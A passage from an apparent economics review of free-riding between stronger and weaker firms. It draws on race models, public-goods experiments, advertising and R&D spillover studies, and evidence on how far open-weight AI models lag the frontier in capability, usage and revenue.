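These figures come from the paper's equations, not from data on AI companies. At a risk of 20 percent, a firm that raced in secret for the full 0.6 years would eventually earn about 60 percent more than its rival, just enough to offset the added danger. With a shorter delay, the firm could not build a large enough lead to make secret racing worthwhile.

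Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. This would protect a firm that slows down from a rival that only pretends to. But they assume in their calculation that a model creates no risk before its release. If internal use is also dangerous, a firm that races in secret faces the danger sooner, which should make secret racing less attractive. The other firm, however, would be exposed to that danger without knowing it.

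### What decides whether the follower gains

The follower gains something in each of these models, but for different reasons and often at a price.

| Model | Follower's share | Follower's profit | Safety | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | Rises towards half of ordinary benefits, but the leader wins the final prize | Higher than in a race, if the follower accepts the deal | Fewer accidents | The follower can return to the race |
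| Xu and colleagues | All of the second period or none | Positive only if the incumbent gives up the customer | Not modelled | Openness helps the entrant more than experience ties the customer to the incumbent |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Larger for the firm that stops second | Higher than that of the firm that stops first | Improves only when both stop | Stopping is permanent and visible |
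| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Catches up with the leader | Higher than in a race | Risk disappears once both keep pace with safety | The follower slows down after catching up |

None of the four models includes a firm that pays for safety research or tests. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but the equations can still be used to estimate the value of faster safety progress. In the example with g = 0.5, raising g to 0.6 would increase the value of two equal, cooperating firms by about 4 percent each, whoever paid for it. Each firm would therefore have a reason to let the other pay.

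## Experiments with unequal players

In the models so far, firms work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. In laboratory experiments, people play similar games for real money. Researchers can make some players stronger than others and see who pays. The players are mostly students and online volunteers, so the results apply to AI companies only by analogy.

### The standard game

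In a *public goods game*, each player receives an endowment of tokens and divides it between a private account and a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, used groups of four. A token in a private account paid its owner one cent, and a token in the pot paid each player half a cent. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and left the group one cent better off in total.

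Two players in each group had 25 tokens a round and two had 50. The rules give these earnings, in cents:

| | Player with 25 tokens | Player with 50 tokens | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 25 | 50 | 150 |
| Everyone contributes everything | 75 | 75 | 300 |
| One player with 25 tokens contributes nothing, the others everything | 87.5 for the free-rider, 62.5 for the other | 62.5 | 275 |

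A player who cares only about money earns the most in any round by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Unlike the earlier library of safety tests, the pot has no cheap first units that would make a small contribution worthwhile. If people contribute anyway, they must have another motive, such as fairness or the hope that others will respond in kind.

### Unequal endowments

Buckley and Croson's main experiment had 36 subjects in nine groups, which stayed together for ten rounds. Everyone knew the endowments, and after each round players learned the group's average contribution. Contributions fell by about three quarters of a token per player per round, as they usually do in such games. The poorer players gave about as many tokens as the richer ones, so the share of their endowment they gave was 11 percentage points higher.

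In the published regression, poorer players gave 1.6 tokens more than richer ones, too small a difference to rule out chance. The paper's other coefficients fit better if the sign is reversed, which would mean that poorer players gave about 7 tokens on average and richer ones about 9, or 28 and 17 percent of their endowments. Either way, the poorer players did not free-ride. The result also contradicts the two theories Buckley and Croson set out to test. Richer players should have given clearly more tokens if players were altruistic, and a larger share of their endowments if players disliked inequality.

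Because the pot pays everyone the same, equal contributions leave the richer players 25 cents a round ahead, just as they would be if nobody contributed. Buckley and Croson nonetheless conclude that equal contributions make inequality worse.

Their own explanation is that people feel obliged to contribute a fair share, and see that share as a quarter of the group's total regardless of income. Players who had given less than the group average did tend to give more in the next round, making up over half of the difference. But random variation would produce a similar pattern, because an unusually low contribution is likely to be followed by a more typical one. The feedback may also have encouraged players to match each other's amounts, since it showed the average in tokens rather than as a share of income.

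Other experiments show no single pattern. In a game by Rapoport and Suleiman, which paid out only if contributions reached a threshold, richer and poorer players gave the same percentage of their endowments. *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations* (Reuben and Riedl, 2013) lists seven earlier experiments with unequal endowments. Inequality lowered total contributions in three, raised them in two and made no difference in two.

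A player can also be stronger because each token it contributes benefits the group more, which is closer to how most of the earlier models define a stronger firm. Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak varied both productivity and endowments in an experiment reported in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019). The players did best overall when the more productive one also had the larger endowment, and cooperation soon broke down when the less productive one had it.

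### Unequal benefits

Reuben and Riedl compared unequal endowments with unequal benefits. Their 210 subjects played in groups of three for ten rounds. Most players had 20 points, and each point contributed returned half a point to every member. In some groups, one player had 40 points, and in others, one player received 0.75 points for each point contributed. The table shows average contributions for the 81 subjects who could not punish each other. The earnings are calculated from the payoff rule.

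| Type of group | Player | Contribution | Share of endowment | Earnings per round | Contribution in last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | All three | 4.2 | 21% | 22.1 | 2.2 |
| One has 40 points but can contribute at most 20 | Poorer | 6.8 | 34% | 24.7 | 4.2 |
| | Richer | 9.4 | 24% | 42.1 | 5.6 |
| One has 40 points and can contribute them all | Poorer | 7.5 | 37% | 24.5 | 5.2 |
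| | Richer | 9.1 | 23% | 43.0 | 4.1 |
| One benefits more from the pot | Lower benefit | 8.6 | 43% | 24.9 | 6.7 |
| | Higher benefit | 9.9 | 49% | 30.5 | 7.8 |

The richer players gave slightly more points but a much smaller share of their endowment, and they ended up far richer. The poorer players gained more, finishing between 4 and 5 points above their endowment, while the richer players gained 2 or 3.

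The last type of group comes closest to Olson's case. The member with the higher benefit paid 36 percent of the cost and received 43 percent of the benefit, while each of the others paid 32 percent and received 29 percent. The player with the most to gain therefore paid less relative to its benefit than the others did, contrary to Olson's claim that the small exploit the large. But the difference is small, and there were only six or seven groups of each type, with widely varying averages.

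### What punishment changes

The other 129 subjects could punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. A player could give up one point to take three away from another. Without this option, contributions had declined in every type of group. With it, some groups of each type reached full contribution, and the rest settled on stable rules that depended on how the players differed:

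- When the richer player could contribute everything, contributions were proportional to endowments, so the richer player gave about twice as much.
- When the richer player could contribute at most 20 points, everyone gave similar amounts.
- When one player benefited more from the pot, everyone again gave similar amounts.

These rules have different effects on who ends up richer. If everyone contributes as much as possible, all three players in the first type of group earn 40 points each, before punishment costs. In the second, the poorer players earn 30 each and the richer one earns 50. In the third, the players with the lower benefit earn 30 each and the other earns 45. Punishment can therefore end free-riding without removing a stronger player's advantage.

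People also find it harder to agree on a rule when benefits differ. Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students who were not playing what each member should fairly contribute. For equal groups, 59 percent said everyone should contribute the maximum, but only 31 percent said this for groups with unequal benefits. In those groups, players also tended to punish in ways that favoured themselves. In an earlier experiment by Reuben and Riedl, punishment worked less well in such groups because players with low benefits were reluctant to contribute more after being punished.

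An AI company's benefit from a shared safety test depends on its customers, its products and its exposure to a scandal, and rivals can only guess how large that benefit is. If the analogy holds, companies should find it easier to agree on contributions proportional to something visible, such as revenue, than on contributions proportional to benefit. They would also need some equivalent of punishment, such as excluding a company that doesn't contribute from later versions of the test.

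### A race between people

Unlike public goods games, the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offered a prize for being ahead and had no common good. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them and told each to play a company in a technology race. The rules come from a family of formal race models that researchers such as Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) had studied by simulation in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*.

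In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small sum in experimental currency, of which 100 units were worth £2:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

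Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

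The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and their expected payoff is 99 units. A small lead wins the whole prize, as in the early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

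The strongest pattern in Fernández Domingos and Han's unplanned analyses was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the odds were 2.3 times as high. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that players match each other's risks.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result is statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. According to the same regression's coefficients, the player who was ahead was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when both had just chosen it. The game's rules also let a player who is too far behind to catch up choose Unsafe without any danger, because only winners suffer setbacks. A struggling AI company does not have this protection if it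 causes an accident.

Both players in the experiment start in the same position with the same abilities, and one falls behind only by choosing Safe more often. Neither is a weaker player in the sense of the earlier models. The results show how people react to falling behind, but they don't show whether a company with less money or talent would behave the same way.

### The same race played by language models

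In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, but its older GPT-5-nano did so only 17 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22 and 33 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

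The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash went from always choosing Unsafe to choosing it 54 percent of the time, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent. The rival's previous choice best predicted what people did next, but among the models this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5.

The paper's title refers to a difference in variety. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, whereas three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Some of this contrast is expected, because the human sample consists of hundreds of people, while each model is a single system run repeatedly. The contrast still means that a model whose average behavior is human-like can be a poor substitute for a population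 of human players.

A short description in the prompt could outweigh all other factors in the models' choices. When the researchers described the company's head as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed test of a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of cases but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 percent.

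In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. This resembles the human pattern, but the model's pattern reversed when the prompt described a company head who was fairly or very willing to take risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position. These results may matter if companies let language models make strategic decisions, but they are not evidence about how managers behave.

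### A common good and a contest together

Experiments like these can separate motives that are hard to tell apart in company data. For example, contributing never raises a player's earnings in a single round of the basic public goods game, so a player who contributes must have a motive other than that round's earnings. But the race experiment capped total bonuses at £5, and a student who gives more out of guilt doesn't have to justify it to shareholders. Experiments by Cardenas in rural Colombia are somewhat closer to real life, because the players were villagers who knew how wealthy their neighbours were. Greater inequality reduced their cooperation over a shared resource.

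None of the experiments described here combines a public good with a contest for market share. In the public goods games, a player loses nothing when another player gets richer. In the race experiment, one player's caution does not make the other safer, and neither can pay for something both can use.

Buckley and Croson's game would combine the two if the player with the highest earnings in each round also won a prize. The pot pays everyone equally, so the winner would be whoever kept the most tokens. A poorer player can keep at most 25 tokens and could not beat a richer player who kept more. The prize would therefore give poorer players little reason to cut their contributions, but the two richer players would compete to keep the most. If both richer players stopped contributing and the two poorer players continued to give equal amounts, each poorer player would get back exactly what they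 put in.

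## Evidence from advertising, research and open-source software

Companies in real markets can share an investment while competing for customers, which none of the experiments allowed. But nobody randomly assigns companies to pay or not, so researchers need another way to identify the effects of the spending. The studies below cover medicines, milk, industrial research and open-source software, and they apply to AI only by analogy.

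### Antidepressants on television

Drug companies began advertising antidepressants on American television in 1999, after the regulator eased its rules on how much risk information an advert must contain. An advert for Pfizer's Zoloft may send a viewer to a doctor who prescribes Eli Lilly's Prozac, in which case Pfizer has paid to find its rival a customer. Shapiro (2018) measured this spillover in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*.

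Shapiro estimated the effect of television advertising on antidepressant sales by comparing counties on either side of the borders between local television markets. Simply comparing high-advertising and low-advertising areas would be misleading, because companies tend to advertise most where they expect to sell most. In Ohio, for example, five counties in the Cleveland market border five in the Columbus market. People on the two sides live in similar places but see different amounts of advertising whenever a company buys more airtime in one city than in the other. If Zoloft prescriptions then rise on the side with more Zoloft advertising relative to the other, the advertising is the likely cause. Shapiro made this comparison at 153 borders, using monthly prescriptions from 1997 to 2003. As a check, he tested whether adverts for over-the-counter sleeping aids also appeared to raise antidepressant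 sales, and found no economically important effect.

His basic estimate, for a brand's monthly prescriptions Q, is

log Q = 0.334 log Q₋₁ + 0.0240a − 0.00216a² + 0.0164r − 0.00094r² − 0.00134ar + controls

Q₋₁ is the previous month's figure, a is the brand's own advertising and r is its rivals' advertising, both in dollars per 100 people. The controls account for permanent differences between the two sides of a border and for changes shared by both sides in a given quarter. The first dollar of a brand's own advertising raises its sales that month by about 2.2 percent, and the first dollar of its rivals' advertising raises them by about 1.6 percent.

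The term in *ar* gives brands a reason to free-ride, because a brand's advertising has less effect when its rivals also advertise. When rivals spend $10 per 100 people, about the most that Zoloft's rivals ever spent in Boston, the brand's first dollar of advertising has less than half its usual effect.

When Shapiro left out the border comparison and the controls, advertising seemed mainly to move patients between brands, with an effect on brand choice more than five times its effect on market size. With both included, the effect on market size was about twice the effect on brand choice.

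### Who gained from the adverts

Shapiro also estimated a model in which a patient and doctor choose first whether to use an antidepressant, then which type, then which brand. In the model, 10 percent more advertising for Zoloft raises its sales by 0.27 percent and those of Prozac and GlaxoSmithKline's Paxil by 0.13 percent each. The rivals sell more without paying for the adverts, but their market share falls slightly for a short time. About 90 percent of the effect on brand choice disappears within two months, while the effect on the size of the market takes six months to fade as much. In January 2002, spending an extra dollar per 100 people on Zoloft adverts would have produced about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions that month, only about 20,000 of them for Zoloft.

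Later work suggests the same. Shapiro (2022) found that 10 percent more antidepressant advertising led to 0.3 percent more new prescriptions and had no effect on prices, switching between drugs or the use of generic versions. *The effects of physician and consumer advertising on prescription drug demand*, a dissertation on 105 drugs, found that advertising to consumers had a 15 percent spillover to competitors, whereas advertising to doctors hurt them. Brands with larger market shares also spent more of their budgets on advertising to consumers. That fits Olson's expectation that the largest members of a group pay for the common good, though large brands also got more from consumer advertising.

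It is less certain that drug companies deliberately free-rode. In Shapiro's data, when rivals spent an extra dollar per 100 people in a television market, a brand spent about three cents less. It was also about 7 percentage points less likely to advertise there if any rival did. These figures come from whole television markets, without the border comparison. The same pattern could also have arisen if companies took turns advertising because viewers pay little attention to a second antidepressant advert in the same month.

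Shapiro had no data on the companies' actual profits, so he estimated the effect on profit with a simulation. The simulation covers Atlanta in 2000, when only Prozac and Paxil advertised, and assumes that each company chooses its advertising to maximise its own long-run profit.

| | Eli Lilly (Prozac) | GlaxoSmithKline (Paxil) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly advertising per 100 people, late in the year | Nearly $9 | About $3 |
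| Monthly profit in Atlanta before the simulated year | $3.2 million | $2.7 million |
| Monthly profit at the end of the year | $4.1 million | $3.6 million |

GlaxoSmithKline pays for about a quarter of the advertising and gets half of the increase in profit, partly because it also sells another antidepressant, Wellbutrin. The gap between the two companies' profits therefore stays at $0.5 million. Roma and Perrone (2010), in *Generic Advertising, Brand Advertising and Price Competition*, use a theoretical model to show that such a gap could narrow or widen. The weaker firm's free-riding narrows it if common advertising is very effective or the firms are similar. Otherwise, the stronger firm gains more.

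Shapiro calculates that if the two companies chose their advertising together, they would spend about 50 percent more on it and earn about 10 percent more. A campaign run for all antidepressant makers would cost almost four times what the two competitors spend, enlarge the market by 18 percent and raise the industry's profits by 14 percent. Shapiro calls these figures an upper limit because they assume that companies acting alone free-ride as skilfully as possible. The simulation also keeps prices and sales visits to doctors fixed, and assumes that an advert naming no brand would attract as many patients as a branded one. Eli Lilly advertised Prozac far less than the simulation predicts, so the companies were probably not making the calculation the model assumes.

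### Milk in New England

*Optimal Brand and Generic Advertising Policies in a Dynamic Differentiated Product Oligopoly* (Tchumtchoua and Cotterill, 2010) studies supermarket milk in Boston, Hartford and Providence from 1996 to 2000. Two advertised brands, Hood and Garelick, competed with the supermarkets' own-label milk, and a common campaign promoted milk in general. In the study's model, the brands do not set the common campaign's budget (compulsory levies often pay for such campaigns), so no brand could free-ride by cutting its contribution. The study is relevant here because it bears on whether a common campaign helps all sellers equally.

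| | Effect on sales of 10% more common advertising | Average monthly brand advertising in Boston | Share of Boston milk volume, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | +8.5% | $59,037 | Rose from 8% to about 17% |
| Garelick | +10.1% | $36,815 | Fell |
| Own label | −5.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero | None | Fell |

The common campaign seems to have favoured the two brands over own-label milk, which had the largest share of the market. Tchumtchoua and Cotterill suggest that shoppers responded to it by buying more expensive milk. Weighted by each seller's average sales, the estimates imply that a 10 percent increase in common advertising would reduce total milk sales by about half a percent, though the own-label estimate is too uncertain for that figure to be very reliable. Evidently, a campaign meant to enlarge a market can also shift sales between sellers.

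The campaign cannot explain why Hood gained share while Garelick lost it over the same years, because it helped Garelick at least as much as Hood. Hood advertised its own brand more often and more heavily than Garelick did, and its price moved closer to those of Garelick and own-label milk. Tchumtchoua and Cotterill think that advertising and price together explain Hood's gain.

Their estimates suggest that price mattered more. Doubling Hood's own advertising would raise its sales by only about 1 percent. If Hood's price fell by about 20 cents a gallon relative to the others and nothing else changed, its share in the model would rise from 8 to 17 percent. The estimated response to price has a wide margin of error, so this shows only that a modest price change could have been enough to produce a rise of that size.

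Tchumtchoua and Cotterill had no equivalent of Shapiro's borders to isolate changes in advertising unrelated to demand, and they acknowledge that this biases all of their advertising estimates. If spending on the common campaign rose in months when people would have bought more branded milk anyway, the estimates would exaggerate the campaign's effect.

According to the study's model, with the common campaign running, the most profitable advertising budget in Boston would have been about $1,400 a month for Hood and about $300 for Garelick, so both brands would have relied almost entirely on the campaign. Hood instead spent over forty times its modelled budget and doubled its share. Either Hood wasted most of the money, or the model underestimates the effect of brand advertising.

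### Research that reaches other firms

A firm's nearest rivals often learn from its research but also lose customers because of it, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated them by using the fact that firms with similar technology do not always have similar customers.

They placed American firms in two "spaces", one for technology and one for product markets. Two firms are close in the first if they patent in similar fields, and close in the second if they sell similar products. For each firm i, one can then add up the research of all other firms, counting close ones more:

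exposure of firm i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼRⱼ

Researchers can add up other firms' research in two ways to estimate how it affects a given firm. Weighting each firm's research by how close its technology is to the given firm's measures the knowledge that the given firm might pick up. Weighting it by how close their product markets are measures the research that might take the given firm's customers. A statistical comparison across firms and years can then estimate the effect of each sum while holding the other constant.

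In an example with invented numbers, when one firm spends $100 on research, a firm with the same technology gains $4 and a firm with the same customers loses $5.

| The other firm has | Closeness in technology | Closeness in product markets | Effect of $100 of its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar technology, different customers | 0.9 | 0.1 | +$3.10 |
| Similar technology, similar customers | 0.9 | 0.9 | −$0.90 |
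| Different technology, similar customers | 0.1 | 0.9 | −$4.10 |

A boom in a technology could make all firms in the field do more research and earn more, even if none learned from the others. Bloom and his co-authors therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons that had little to do with any one firm's prospects.

"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" finds that technology spillovers outweigh business stealing. The *private return* to research is what the firm that pays for it earns, and the *social return* is what the whole economy earns. Business stealing, in which a firm wins customers from its rivals, adds to the private return but not to the social one. The social return was at least twice the private return, so firms probably do too little research from society's point of view. If business stealing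 had been the larger effect, they might have been doing too much, as in an arms race.

This does not show that a weaker competitor gains from the leader's research. In the invented example, a firm with several neighbours of the first kind benefits from other firms' research overall, but loses from the research of a direct rival with the same technology. In the models of cost-reducing research, a rival's research likewise reduced a firm's sales whenever the spillover was below one half.

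Smaller firms generated lower social returns because more of them worked in technological niches, where few other firms could use their results. A firm in a niche probably also finds less to copy, since firms with similar technology can usually use each other's results. Small AI developers may differ because many of them use much the same methods as the largest companies, so they could both contribute more to other firms and copy more from them.

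Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. If the absolute gap between the two returns stayed the same, the private return fell by a third. Free-riding by others could have caused that fall, but so could research becoming harder.

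### Firms that improve free software

Anyone can use open-source software, so a firm that pays its programmers to improve it also helps its competitors. In most of the earlier models, a firm has good reason to leave such work to others. Nagle (2018), in *Learning by Contributing*, found that firms that contributed got up to 100 percent more productive value from the software than similar firms that only used it.

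Nagle's explanation is that contributors learn from the feedback of more experienced users and then make better use of the software in their own business. This learning differs from absorptive capacity, which a firm can also build through research it keeps secret. In the library of safety tests, a test was worth the same to a firm no matter who had built it. If a firm also learns to use the whole library by building a test, it has less incentive to free-ride, because a free-rider avoids the cost of building the test but doesn't gain that knowledge. Mercedes-Benz, in its own account of the research, adds that the advantage lasts as long as a company keeps contributing.

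The main threat to this finding is selection. Firms with excellent programmers may be more likely to contribute, and would have used the software better even without contributing. Nagle matched contributors with comparable non-contributors, which removes differences that appear in the data, and followed firms over time, which removes differences that never change. Neither method fully accounts for a firm that hires strong engineers and, because of them, both starts to contribute and becomes more productive.

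The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Nagle put it at 11 percent. That figure is not strictly comparable with "up to 100 percent", which describes the most favourable case, but the difference matters to a firm deciding whether to contribute. If the software is worth $1 million a year to a firm that only uses it, a 100 percent advantage makes contributing worthwhile at any cost below $1 million a year, while an 11 percent advantage makes it worthwhile only below $110,000.

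Firms can benefit from open-source software without contributing to it. *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity* (Nagle, 2016) found that using free open-source software made firms more productive, and not only because it saved them money. The published version, *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (Nagle, 2019), found measurable gains only among firms with complementary capabilities. A small firm may therefore have free access to the software but lack the capabilities to use it well.

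Changelog's *Learn by contributing* notes that the study of contributors covers large organisations. A small firm might learn more from outside experts because it has fewer of its own, or might be unable to spare a programmer long enough to learn anything. Nagle measured productivity, not market share, so contributors may have become more productive without taking customers from the free-riders.

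### From these markets to AI

The antidepressant and milk studies belong to the demand channel. In both, common benefits went to sellers that had not chosen to pay for them. The common effect of antidepressant advertising lasted longer than the brand effect, but the effect of the common milk campaign disappeared after about four months, while that of brand advertising for milk took about a year. So a free-rider's gain does not always outlast the payer's private advantage.

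The border comparison also cannot show how much of the spillover in antidepressants comes from viewers forgetting which brand they saw and how much comes from doctors preferring another one. If doctors cause most of the spillover, the closest parallel in AI is a business that becomes interested through one developer's publicity and then buys whichever model its software supplier offers. A person who taps an advert and subscribes immediately gives rivals much less chance to benefit.

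Research and open-source software belong mainly to the cost channel. Bloom and his co-authors used a measure that includes knowledge spread by any route, such as publications, departing staff and reverse-engineered products, so it cannot show how much of the spillover would remain if firms stopped publishing. An AI company deciding whether to publish a method needs to know this, because a rival that would soon have learned the method anyway gains little from the paper. Large AI developers also work on similar technology and sell to similar customers, so the average result for American industry is a poor guide to what they gain or lose from each other's research.

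Nagle's result may apply best to shared testing software. A small developer that writes safety tests for an open framework such as Inspect could get comments from specialists it could not afford to hire, and use those comments to test its own models better. But the developers most willing to write such tests may already have the best safety staff. A fair trial would offer free engineering help to a randomly chosen half of the small developers that want to contribute, then compare how well the two halves find faults in their own models.

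## Evidence from the AI market

AI companies share research and models while competing for the same customers, so their market provides direct evidence about free-riding. The stronger firms are the developers whose models score highest. These are currently mostly American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Many of the followers are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, that publish their weights. These followers are not simply free-riders, because they use what the leaders publish but also give their own models to everyone, including the leaders.

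Researchers have measured the gap in capability fairly well. They know much less about market share, and very little about profit.

### The lag in capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag the frontier, its researchers took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. In an earlier analysis, they found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on this measure open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the frontier.

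The test favors the followers. The researchers repeatedly resampled the scores and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher actual score, the lag grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

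The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower four months behind may therefore need much longer than four months to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, calls this catch-up time the forward-looking gap, while Epoch measures the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap matters more to a customer deciding whether to wait for a cheaper model, but it has to be forecast.

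The true gap may also be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, outside hosting services may run open models badly, which would make the models look worse on private tests than they really are.

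In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models' cyberattack skills with 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months, so here the followers did gain ground. The network had no active defenders. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the results probably understate their skills slightly.

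Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months on a cyber index in October 2026, and that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) uses a different general index and puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

| Skill tested | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
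|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General, Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General, other index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber, AISI's tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber, AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
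| Cyber, Epoch's index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row does not mean that the cyber lag grew again after July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

A follower can also lead in one skill while trailing in another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, developers in a blind comparison preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It did much worse on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government evaluation, which The Decoder covered in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, it scored 32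 percent, while the leaders averaged 76 percent.

### Use, prices and revenue

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, examines the use of open models with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), although they cost about six times as much on average as open models. At those average prices, open models would receive about 4 percent of customers' spending.

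OpenRouter is an unusual part of the market. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several of the most popular models there are Chinese, but calls this misleading because most people who use Claude probably do so elsewhere. Leaving out that use makes the followers' share look too large. OpenRouter's data also exclude companies that run open models on their own computers, which makes the followers' share look too small.

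More recent evidence of growth comes mainly from executives' remarks, which do not measure market share. The head of the software company Kong said in July 2026 that use of open-weight models had surged in the previous quarter because the leading models were too expensive, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models could handle many routine tasks and cost up to 50 times less.

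AISI did compare costs, at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average costs were:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Tasks the open model must sell to match the revenue from one closed-model task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

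At these prices, DeepSeek could handle most of the work in the market and still earn much less than Anthropic. It might earn nothing from some of that work, since anyone can host its model. AISI ran the open models through other companies' servers. Usage and downloads are therefore poor measures of a follower's revenue, and some of the gain from open weights goes to hosting companies and customers.

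Anthropic, one of the leaders, had annual recurring revenue of more than $65 billion in August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The figure is unaudited and converts current sales into a yearly rate. Cloutier and colleagues also write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If they are right, the followers became able to compete for this revenue about a year and a half after R1 seemed to threaten it, though this does not show whether customers have switched.

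Profit is even harder to judge. Epoch's essay names research costs as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, so a follower that copied others' research could in principle reach profit sooner. But the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Copying has not freed them from doing their own research, which is consistent with what absorptive capacity would predict. Low prices may also pass any savings on to customers, as in the earlier invented example where the weaker firm sold more and earned less.

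### Copying with and without consent

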